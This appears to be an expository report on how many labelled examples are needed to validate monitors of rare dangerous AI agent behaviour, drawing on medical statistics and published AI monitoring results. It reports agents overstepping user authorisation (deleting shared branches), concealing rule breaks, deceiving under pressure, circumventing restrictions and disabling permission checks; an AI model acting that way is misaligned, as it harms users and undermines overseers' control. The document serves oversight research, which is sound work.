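# How many examples are needed to validate detectors of rare dangerous AI behaviour

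## What it means to validate a detector of rare dangerous actions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step. Companies now let agents run commands, edit files and send data with little supervision. A detector is a program that checks what an agent does and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. Validating a detector means measuring how often it catches dangerous behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, using examples that people have already labelled correctly. Most of the statistics come from medicine, which evaluates diagnostic tests in the same way.

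Current agents rarely take dangerous actions, so testers have few real examples to work with. If a detector catches nine out of ten, its true detection rate may be much higher or lower than 90%. The number of examples a test needs depends on what the testers want to claim from the result.

### From behaviour to alarm

Most steps an agent takes include a tool call, which is a request to run a command, fetch a web page or write a file. Some detectors use only the tool calls. Others use the whole transcript, including the user's messages and the agent's written reasoning. A third kind, the activation probe, uses activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

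The simplest probe is a short formula, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write as

score = θ · Agg(A)

Here A is a table of activations with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word). Agg collapses the rows into a single row, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last. θ is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe multiplies the single row by θ entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is high when the activations resemble those of the dangerous examples in training. Probes take little compute because, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out, they reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas the alternative is to have a second language model process the full text.

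Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous behaviour but also produces more false alarms. Any measure of how much a detector catches is therefore specific to one threshold.

Testers also have to choose the alarm unit, which is whether they count alarms per action, per session or per task. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of actions will wrongly flag far more than 1% of sessions if each session contains hundreds of actions.

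### Counting hits and false alarms

An event is one confirmed example of the behaviour the detector should catch. A harmless example is one confirmed example without it. Suppose testers collect 20 events and 1,000 harmless examples and run a detector on all of them at a fixed threshold. These counts are invented:

| | Events | Harmless examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 10 | 25 |
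| No alarm | 5 | 990 | 995 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags, 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so testers learn nothing more about sensitivity by collecting more harmless examples.

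Prevalence is the share of events among all cases in the setting where the detector will run. It cannot be calculated from this table, because the testers chose to make events about 2% of the test set. Tyagi and Heimersheim built test sets that were half events and half harmless examples, which is a reasonable way to measure the two rates but does not resemble any real deployment. Prevalence matters a great deal to the people who answer the alarms, because it affects what share of the alarms are real. In the table, 15 of 25 alarms are real, but in ordinary traffic, with far fewer events, the share would be much smaller.

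Another 20 events, gathered the same way, might have given 13 hits or 17. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For sensitivity, the interval's width depends mainly on the number of events.

The AUROC, a common measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the chance that a random event scores higher than a random harmless example. In the invented test, there are 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 ways to pair an event with a harmless example. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the event has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every event scores higher than every harmless example.

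A high AUROC can sit alongside low sensitivity. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for deception by agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns triggered an alarm, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1% it caught 18.9%. Halving the false alarms cost two thirds of the catches, and nothing in the figure of 0.979 would have warned of it. (The two rates also have different alarm units: the false alarms are per turn and the catches are per run.)

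Comparisons between detectors can also depend on the metric. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared activation probes with detectors that prompt a language model to judge an agent's behaviour. When every detector had a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the misbehaviour began than the prompted detectors did. In one of the test environments, the two kinds of detector were closer on AUROC.

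### Building a detector and validating it

Some examples train a detector, as when a program learns the weights θ. Others help its designers choose between versions, settings or thresholds. The rest measure how well the finished detector works. Measuring performance on examples from the first two groups tends to overstate it, because the designers have already adjusted the detector to get those examples right. In machine learning, a "validation set" usually means the examples used to choose settings. From here on, this report uses "validation" in the medical sense, which requires data that played no part in building or tuning the detector.

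Tyagi and Heimersheim's title could mislead a reader on this point, because they made the events scarce only for training. They found that probes could work when trained on as few as one to ten events, alongside hundreds or thousands of harmless examples. The tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers. They had many more examples of both than they used for training, so they could validate each probe on a separate test set with plenty of them.

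Someone with only ten real events is in a worse position. Ten may be enough to build a useful detector and still be far too few to show that it is useful. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge part of this problem. For their main results, they set aside no events for choosing the probes' settings, reasoning that a team with only a handful could not spare any. But a team that trains on all its events has none left to measure how well the detector works.

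### How rare the events are

Most published rates come from AI companies' monitoring of their own staff's use. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Other clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (single responses by the model). Across all internal use of the model, the company counted a few dozen significant incidents.

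Later figures are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions, and launches of further agents with permission checks disabled in under 0.001%. The company also acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions. The trade news site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the model.

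All these counts come from the companies' own detectors and leave out whatever those detectors missed, so the true rates could be higher. The counts still give an idea of the scale of the problem.

The expected number of actions needed to find a given number of events is that number divided by the rate. At one event per 100,000 actions, 100 natural events require

100 ÷ (1/100,000) = 10,000,000 actions.

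If one action in 500,000 is dangerous, a tester needs to collect 50 million actions, on average, to find 100 dangerous ones. If the rate is one in 100,000, 10 million actions will contain 100 dangerous ones on average, but a tester might find 85 or 115.

A company with heavy traffic can easily collect the actions, but labelling them is harder. At one minute per action, 10 million actions would take more than 80 years of full-time work. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless action in 1,000 as dangerous, they will produce about 10,000 false events, far more than the 100 real ones. In practice, companies have a model filter the traffic first, and people review only what it flags. This makes the work possible, but events the model misses never enter the test set, so a detector that misses similar events will look better than it is.

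Harmless examples pose no such problem. Nearly everything an agent does is harmless, and ten thousand examples are easy to get.

### Anthropic's test of auto mode

A test that Anthropic published for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows this imbalance in a working product. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in which a detector decides whether to approve each action. Each alarm blocks a single action, and the agent then looks for a safer way to proceed.

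The detector described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long set of written criteria. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results the tools return, as well as the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the detector to approve an action. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, never reach the detector. For the rest, a first stage gives an immediate yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. The wording of the final instruction, rather than a numerical threshold, controls how readily each stage blocks an action.

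Anthropic was most concerned about what it calls overeager actions, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The command would have been harmless if the user had asked for exactly that. Labelling such an action requires working out what the user had authorised, which is slower and more open to dispute than recognising a dangerous command.

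Anthropic ran the detector on three sets of examples:

| Test set | Size | Source | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 10,000 | Tool calls from employees' use of Claude Code | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | Generated attempts to send sensitive data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

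The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and lets more dangerous actions through, the same trade that a higher threshold makes.

The false-alarm rate, about 40 blocked calls out of 10,000, is the best-supported figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether it checked that every one of those calls was harmless, but this matters little. If dangerous actions are as rare as its monitoring suggests, 10,000 ordinary calls would contain one or two at most.

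Anthropic explains that the set has only 52 examples because each one requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about nine missed actions, which leaves a wide range of possible values for the true rate. Anthropic nonetheless calls 17% "the honest number", and is right to prefer it to the lower figure from the synthetic set. The first-stage figure of 6.6% may be an average over repeated runs, since it matches no whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%).

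The 1,000 synthetic examples are attempts that Anthropic generated, such as sending sensitive data to an outside web address or pushing code to an untrusted server. They allow a much more precise measurement, but they measure something different from the real actions. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions depended on whether the user had consented, which is seldom in question when the attempt is to send passwords to a stranger's server. Pooling the two sets would give about 66 misses in 1,052, or 6.3%. The synthetic examples would determine nearly all of that figure, even though it looks well supported.

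Anthropic had also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the detector should receive as input. The true miss rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than 17%, but measuring the difference would require fresh events. A later test avoided this problem by using attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The safety company Apollo Research ran it before auto mode became the default on several Claude plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Those attacks were synthetic, so they could not replace the 52 actions as a measure of how often the detector misses a real overeager action.

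## How many events are needed to measure sensitivity

A detector with true sensitivity Se has probability Se of catching each event in a test. If the n events are independent, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The spread of that distribution determines how far the measured sensitivity is likely to fall from Se.

### The planning formula

Write 1 for a caught event and 0 for a missed one. The average of these values is Se. Their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

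Se × (1 − Se)² + (1 − Se) × Se² = Se(1 − Se).

The measured sensitivity is the mean of n such values. Averaging n independent values divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical gap between the measured sensitivity and the true one:

standard error = √(Se(1 − Se)/n)

In the invented test that caught 15 of 20 events, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or nearly 10 percentage points. That is about two events, so a second set of 20 could easily have given 13 or 17 hits.

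When n is fairly large, the binomial distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Testers who want a margin of d on either side set d equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for n:

n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se)/d²

Rounded up, the formula gives these numbers of events for a 95% confidence interval:

| Expected sensitivity | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
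|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 95% | 19 | 73 | 203 | 457 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many events. A more sensitive detector needs fewer events for the same margin because its results vary less, but that margin is less useful. For example, a sensitivity of 95%, plus or minus 5 points, means the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

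Only events count towards n, however many harmless examples the test includes. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, collecting 139 naturally occurring events takes about 14 million actions.

The formula also requires testers to guess the sensitivity before measuring it. Thulin (2013) warns in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the test will be too small if the true value is closer to 50% than the guess. Testers who plan for 90% and collect 139 events will have a margin of nearly 7 points, rather than 5, if the detector catches only 80%. Assuming 50% is always safe, but a 5-point margin then requires 385 events, far more than a good detector needs.

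### Why the simple interval fails near 100%

Most introductory textbooks give the Wald interval, which is the measured sensitivity plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from the measured sensitivity because the true value is unknown. This method fails when a detector catches all n events in a test, because the standard error becomes √(1 × 0/n), which is zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, whether the test had five events or five thousand.

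If a detector has a true sensitivity of 95% and the test contains 20 events, the detector will catch all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When it does, the interval has zero width and excludes the true value. Anglin (2026) simulated this case in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* and found that the supposed 95% interval contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 events, and 40% of the time with 10.

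A larger test doesn't always make the interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the simple 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%, which could be the miss rate of an excellent detector. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, close to the intended 95%, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one miss, which occur about 15% of the time. One miss gives an interval whose upper end is about 2.96/n. At 592 trials that value is just below 0.5%, so all of those intervals exclude the true rate.

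Brown and colleagues show that the simple interval can be unreliable even when the test should produce at least five or ten of each outcome, which textbooks often say is enough. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, the expected number of each outcome is 20, but the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The better-known repair dates from Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. It computes the standard error from each candidate value of the true sensitivity, instead of from the measured one. A candidate p belongs in the interval if the measured sensitivity, p̂, lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

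|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval. With x events caught and z = 1.96, they are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

The first term is roughly the sensitivity you would get by adding two catches and two misses to the test results, which moves the centre of the interval towards 50%. For a detector that caught 20 of 20 events, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

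In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) calculated intervals from exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. The lower end of their interval is the sensitivity at which a detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many events as it did, and the upper end is the sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching that many or fewer. For a detector that catches 20 out of 20 events, the interval runs from 83% to 100%. The paper also included charts for choosing a sample size.

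The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The Wilson interval does so about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true values. The lowest figure Anglin found was 89%, with 11 events and a true sensitivity of 95%. Brown and colleagues show that this figure can fall to about 84% when the true value is extremely close to 0 or 100%.

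These failures are less worrying for a detector than they sound, because they understate its sensitivity. In both examples the detector had one or two more misses than expected from its true sensitivity, and the Wilson interval put the miss rate too high.

The guarantee requires more events, because the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson interval. Thulin calculated the difference as about 1/n for n events, almost regardless of the true rate. For an interval 10 points wide at a sensitivity of 90%, Thulin's sample-size formula gives 158 events, compared with 139 from the simple planning formula. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson's for small samples. Some regulators nonetheless require an exact method, and a team that has to defend a minimum sensitivity to sceptical outsiders may find the guarantee worth 19 extra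 events.

### A planning table tested by simulation

Anglin studied programs, many of them language models, that label text for social scientists. Validating them poses the same problem as validating detectors, because the categories of interest are often rare, the programs are often right, and the labelled sets are small. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported their accuracy, fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

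To compare methods, Anglin simulated tests with 10 to 250 cases and true rates from 50% to 95%, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. One method was the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test's own results, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of those samples to measure uncertainty. The basic bootstrap fails in the same way as the Wald interval. If the detector caught every case, every resample will contain only catches, so the interval will have zero width. Anglin fixes this by adding one made-up catch and one made-up miss before drawing 2,000 resamples. This brought the share of intervals containing the true rate back to about 95%, even with 10 cases.

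The paper then gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin. For a sensitivity of 90% within 5 points, it gives 99 events. This looks like a saving on 139, but it comes from a lower standard of confidence. The 99 events are for a 90% interval, which misses the true value one time in ten instead of one time in twenty, and the simple planning formula gives almost the same number, 98. At 95% confidence the figures are as follows:

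| Expected sensitivity and margin | Simple planning formula | Anglin's bootstrap | Agresti–Coull interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, within 10 points | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| 90%, within 5 points | 139 | 138 | 145 |
| 95%, within 10 points | 19 | 23 | 31 |
| 95%, within 5 points | 73 | 78 | 93 |

The Agresti–Coull interval, which Anglin recommends as a default, adds about two catches and two misses to the results and then applies the simple method. The planning formula works well for a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of error of 5 points. For small tests of very good detectors, it gives too few events, such as 19 when a team would need 23 or 31.

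Anglin also converts events into the number of texts to label. If a quarter of the texts belong to the category, getting 99 events requires labelling 396 texts. All these figures assume independent events. Related events, such as several from one session, carry less information.

### The interval for Anthropic's 52 actions

Anthropic published percentages, not counts, for its 52 real overeager actions. The published miss rate of 17% matches only nine misses (17.3%), since eight would be 15.4% and ten would be 19.2%. The count is still an inference, because the published rates may be averages over several runs. Repeating the test evens out any randomness in the detector's answers but adds no events, so the interval should stay about as wide.

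With nine misses, the three methods give these 95% intervals for the true miss rate:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.0% | 27.6% |
| Wilson | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.2% | 30.3% |

The detector might miss as few as one overeager action in eleven or as many as three in ten. The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly matters here, since they differ by about a point at either end and both are more than 20 points wide. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 217 events, four times as many as Anthropic had. Intervals of this kind don't account for how the company found these actions, or for its having already used them for tuning.

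The 52 real actions are still enough to conclude that the detector almost certainly misses a larger share of this kind of overeager action than of synthetic attempts to send data outside, though not to estimate the difference precisely. The detector missed 5.7% of the 1,000 synthetic attempts, and the Wilson interval for that rate, 4.4% to 7.3%, lies entirely below the interval for the real actions.

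### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose a detector catches every event in the test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When m is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − m) is close to −m. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

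m ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Doctors adopted it because they often have to interpret a run of successes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths to use it for more than 30 cases. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule more plainly by saying that if something hasn't happened to n patients, it could quite possibly happen to three of the next n.

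The rule overstates the limit for small tests. With ten events and no misses, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 25.9%. In *Comments and Replies* on the paper by Winkler and colleagues, Browne (2002) proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 25.6%.

Solving the exact formula for n gives the number of events a test needs to establish a minimum sensitivity. If the detector misses one event, the same reasoning applies to the probability of at most one miss, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

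| Minimum sensitivity, with 95% confidence | Events needed with none missed | Events needed with one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even if Anthropic's detector had caught all 52 overeager actions, the result would not have shown a sensitivity of 95%, because the upper limit on the miss rate would have been 5.6%. To show a sensitivity of 99.9%, a detector would have to catch all of 2,995 events. If these events occur naturally once in every 100,000 actions, collecting that many would take about 300 million actions.

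These figures put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because a claim about minimum sensitivity is wrong only if the true sensitivity is lower. The usual Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side, so a team that reports the interval's lower end needs 72 events with no misses, rather than 59, to claim at least 95% sensitivity.

Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores what people knew before the test. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an older dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new dye without a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues start with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. The average of their prior is the old dye's rate, and the prior gives a 5% chance that the new rate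 is more than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit is 0.11%.

The answer depends heavily on that prior. The same paper shows that several priors meant to be uninformative give limits for the 167 patients ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. The old dye was a reasonable guide to the new one, but a detector's record on synthetic examples, the obvious source of a prior, may be a poor guide to its performance on real ones. In Anthropic's case, the miss rate on synthetic examples was a third of the rate on real overeager actions. The rule of three is safer for a team trying to convince outsiders, because they don't have to accept the team's prior.

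The paper's second and stronger objection is that an upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. One author's daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-alarm rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the paper's average estimate gave about 5%. The upper limit, though cautious about the test, understated her risk. Similarly, 59 events with no misses justify the claim that a detector misses at most 5%, but 5% is not an estimate of its miss rate.

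### Planning for precision and planning to pass

The planning formula is for estimating sensitivity, while the zero-miss table is for showing that sensitivity is at least some minimum. A large, precise test can fail to show that minimum. If a detector catches 434 of 457 events, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a Wilson interval from 92.6% to 96.6%. This is a much better measurement than catching 59 of 59 events, but only the 59 of 59 result establishes a minimum of 95%.

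A small test with no room for misses has a different weakness, which is that good detectors usually fail it. A detector with a true sensitivity of 98% has a probability of 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%, of catching 59 events in a row. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true sensitivity of 99.6%. Larger tests can allow some misses and still support the same claim. The binomial distribution gives these chances of passing three tests, each of which would establish a minimum of 95%:

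| Test | True sensitivity 95% | True sensitivity 98% | True sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 events, no misses allowed | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 events, up to 1 miss | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 234 events, up to 6 misses | 5% | 81% | 99% |

A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% passes each test about one time in twenty, which is the risk allowed at 95% confidence. The extra events make it less likely that a detector well above the minimum fails by chance. A team that expects a sensitivity of about 98% and has only 59 events will probably be unable to claim 95%.

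Testers have to choose the number of events and the number of misses allowed before they see any results. Suppose a team plans for 59 events with no misses, gets one miss, and then collects 34 more events so that it can use the 93-event rule, which allows one miss. Each rule on its own would pass a detector with 95% sensitivity about 5% of the time. Because the team has two chances to pass the detector, the probability rises to 7.5%.

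## Where the rule of 100 events comes from and what replaced it

The number of events a test needs depends on the claim being tested, but medical researchers have often used a fixed minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. A non-event is a patient without the outcome, the equivalent of a harmless example. A calibration curve shows how often the outcome occurred at each level of predicted probability. Researchers developed the rule for prediction models, which estimate each patient's probability of an outcome such as a blood clot. A detector is also a prediction model if its score is the probability that an action is dangerous.

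### A rule from one cancer model

The number 100 goes back to *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005). The study used a model that predicted which patients with testicular cancer had only benign tissue in the masses that remained after chemotherapy. Surgeons often remove these masses, and they find only benign tissue in about 45% of the patients who have this surgery. Vergouwe and colleagues wanted to know how many events a new set of patients must contain for researchers to notice that the model has become unreliable. They set the power, the chance of detecting a real fault, at 80%.

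A thesis chapter on the same model, *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*, gives the numbers for several faults:

| Fault in the model | Patients needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted odds twice too high | 99 | 34 |
| Predicted odds 1.5 times too high | 281 | 107 |
| AUROC down from 0.83 to 0.73 | 174 | 70 |
| Calibration slope of 0.6 | 221 | 99 |
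| Calibration slope of 0.8 | 882 | 397 |

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. If a model's odds are 1.5 times too high, it predicts 60% when the true probability is 50%. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8, the outcome occurs in about 85% of the patients given a probability of 90%, and in about 15% of those given 10%.

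The published paper gives slightly different figures: 111 events to detect odds 1.5 times too high, and 81 to 106 to detect the fall in AUROC. Detecting most of these faults takes roughly 100 events or fewer, so the researchers suggested a minimum of 100. They also suggested at least 100 non-events, because the less common of the two outcomes limits what a test can detect.

The thesis chapter treats a slope of 0.8 as a typical degree of error, yet detecting it takes nearly 400 events. The rule of 100 events was therefore, from the start, a minimum for detecting large errors, and the evidence for it came from one model of a common outcome.

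A similar-sounding rule allows one variable in a model for every ten events. It is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. The rule doesn't help anyone decide how many events to test on, and it doesn't always prevent overfitting. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with four variables and trained it on 56 events and 44 non-events, which satisfies the rule. One of the four weights had the wrong sign, and the calibration slope on 10,000 new patients was 0.80. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reviews newer methods for deciding how much data to train on.

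Activation probes don't fit the ten-event rule. A probe often has thousands of weights, so the rule would require tens of thousands of events, but Tyagi and Heimersheim trained useful probes on ten or fewer.

### Testing the rule on two million patients

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six models that predict whether someone will develop cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes within ten years. They had the records of more than two million British patients, enough to treat the results from the whole database as the truth. For each model they drew 10,000 random samples of each size, with sizes set by the number of events, from 5 up to 1,000. Events made up about 3% to 5% of each sample, as in the full database. They then compared the results from the samples with those from the whole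 database.

In samples with 50 events, the average AUROC, in a version adapted to outcomes that develop over time, was within 0.1% of its true value, and the average calibration slope was within 2%. But a real study has only one sample, and single samples varied much more. For one of the cardiovascular models, with a true AUROC of 0.79, just over 80% of the samples with 100 events gave an AUROC within 0.04 of that value. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC became reliable only at around 200 events. Collins and colleagues recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

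They also found published studies that fell far short of this. One tested a surgical risk score on 155 patients, of whom eight died, and reported an AUROC of 0.95 with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. Another had a single event and reported an AUROC of 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The Wald interval for sensitivity similarly fails when a detector misses nothing, because its width shrinks to zero.

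The figure of 200 for calibration curves comes from Van Calster and colleagues, who simulated tests of a perfectly correct model with 50 to 500 events and about as many non-events. The curve varied more from one test to the next than the slope did, so they recommended 200 events and 200 non-events for a curve, and 100 of each for the slope and the average prediction. Sometimes 200 is still too few. One of the models that Collins and colleagues tested overestimated the risk of the women it rated highest, and the curves didn't show the full error even with 1,000 events.

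### Why 100 events can be too many or too few

The main criticism of the rule is that different measures need very different numbers of events. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, showed this with a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. They simulated 1,000 tests of the model at each of two sizes and averaged the widths of the 95% confidence intervals. They then calculated how many events each measure would need for a width they considered precise:

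| Measure | Width with 100 events | Width with 200 events | Target width | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 85 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 531 |

(The target for the ratio of observed to predicted events applies to the ratio's logarithm.) For AUROC, 100 events are more than enough. For the calibration slope, they give an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which is too wide for researchers to tell a well-calibrated model from one with the typical fault in the thesis chapter.

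The number of events needed also depends on how widely the predictions vary. If a model gives nearly everyone a similar probability, the data provide little evidence about whether its predictions are too extreme. In the simulations with the narrowest spread of predictions, the interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

Each event is more informative when events are rare, because the same number of events then comes with many more non-events. Snell and colleagues needed 100 events for a slope interval 0.4 wide when the outcome was rare and the predictions varied widely, but more than 300 when the outcome was common. This helps testers of AI detectors, who have far more harmless examples than any of these medical studies.

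### A separate calculation for each measure

Several of the same researchers then replaced the rule with a set of calculations. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) derived the formulas, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explained them to a medical audience. Researchers choose how wide a confidence interval they will accept for each of four measures, calculate the sample size needed for each, and use the largest.

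The observed/expected ratio, or O/E, is the number of events that occurred divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. If a detector gives each of 10,000 actions a 0.2% probability of being dangerous, it predicts 20 events. If 30 occur, O/E is 1.5.

The calibration slope is the β in

log-odds of an event = α + β × (log-odds predicted by the model),

which researchers fit to the new data. The ideal value is 1. They need O/E as well as the slope, because predictions that are too high in one range and too low in another can still add up to the right total.

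The c-statistic is the AUROC.

Net benefit combines catches and false alarms into one number. With sensitivity Se, false-alarm rate F and prevalence φ, it is

net benefit = Se × φ − F × (1 − φ) × w,

where w is the cost of one false alarm as a fraction of the value of one catch. If a catch is worth four false alarms, w is 1/4. The weight also determines the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, since w = p/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2 in this case. Never acting has a net benefit of zero. Dividing net benefit by φ gives the standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1.

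The calculations require the expected prevalence, AUROC and calibration, the distribution of the model's predictions, and any threshold for acting. Researchers usually take these from the study that built the model and assume perfect calibration, which tends to give a larger sample size. The distribution of predictions is the hardest to anticipate, and the 2024 article suggests a pilot study if it is unknown.

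The article's main example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or will die. Its developers had already tested it on 8,239 patients in London, but vaccines had since changed the disease, so it needed a new test. Riley and colleagues assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate and that the AUROC would be 0.77, as in London. The results were:

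| Measure | Target interval width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, acting at 10% risk | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, acting at 30% risk | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study needs 949 patients and 408 events because of the slope. Measuring only how well the model ranks patients would require 347 patients and 149 events.

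The required number of events depends heavily on the target interval widths, which are a matter of judgement. Narrowing the slope interval from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the requirement to 918 events. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies at each size and compared their calibration curves. With 100 events, the curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of their range. The spread was 5 to 15 points with 408 events and 5 to 10 with 918. They concluded that the improvement from 408 to 918 events would be hard to justify.

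### Applying the calculations to a rare-event detector

The 2021 paper includes an outcome closer to the AI case, mechanical heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients. The calculations required 177 events to estimate the slope, 116 for net benefit, 77 for AUROC and 16 for O/E.

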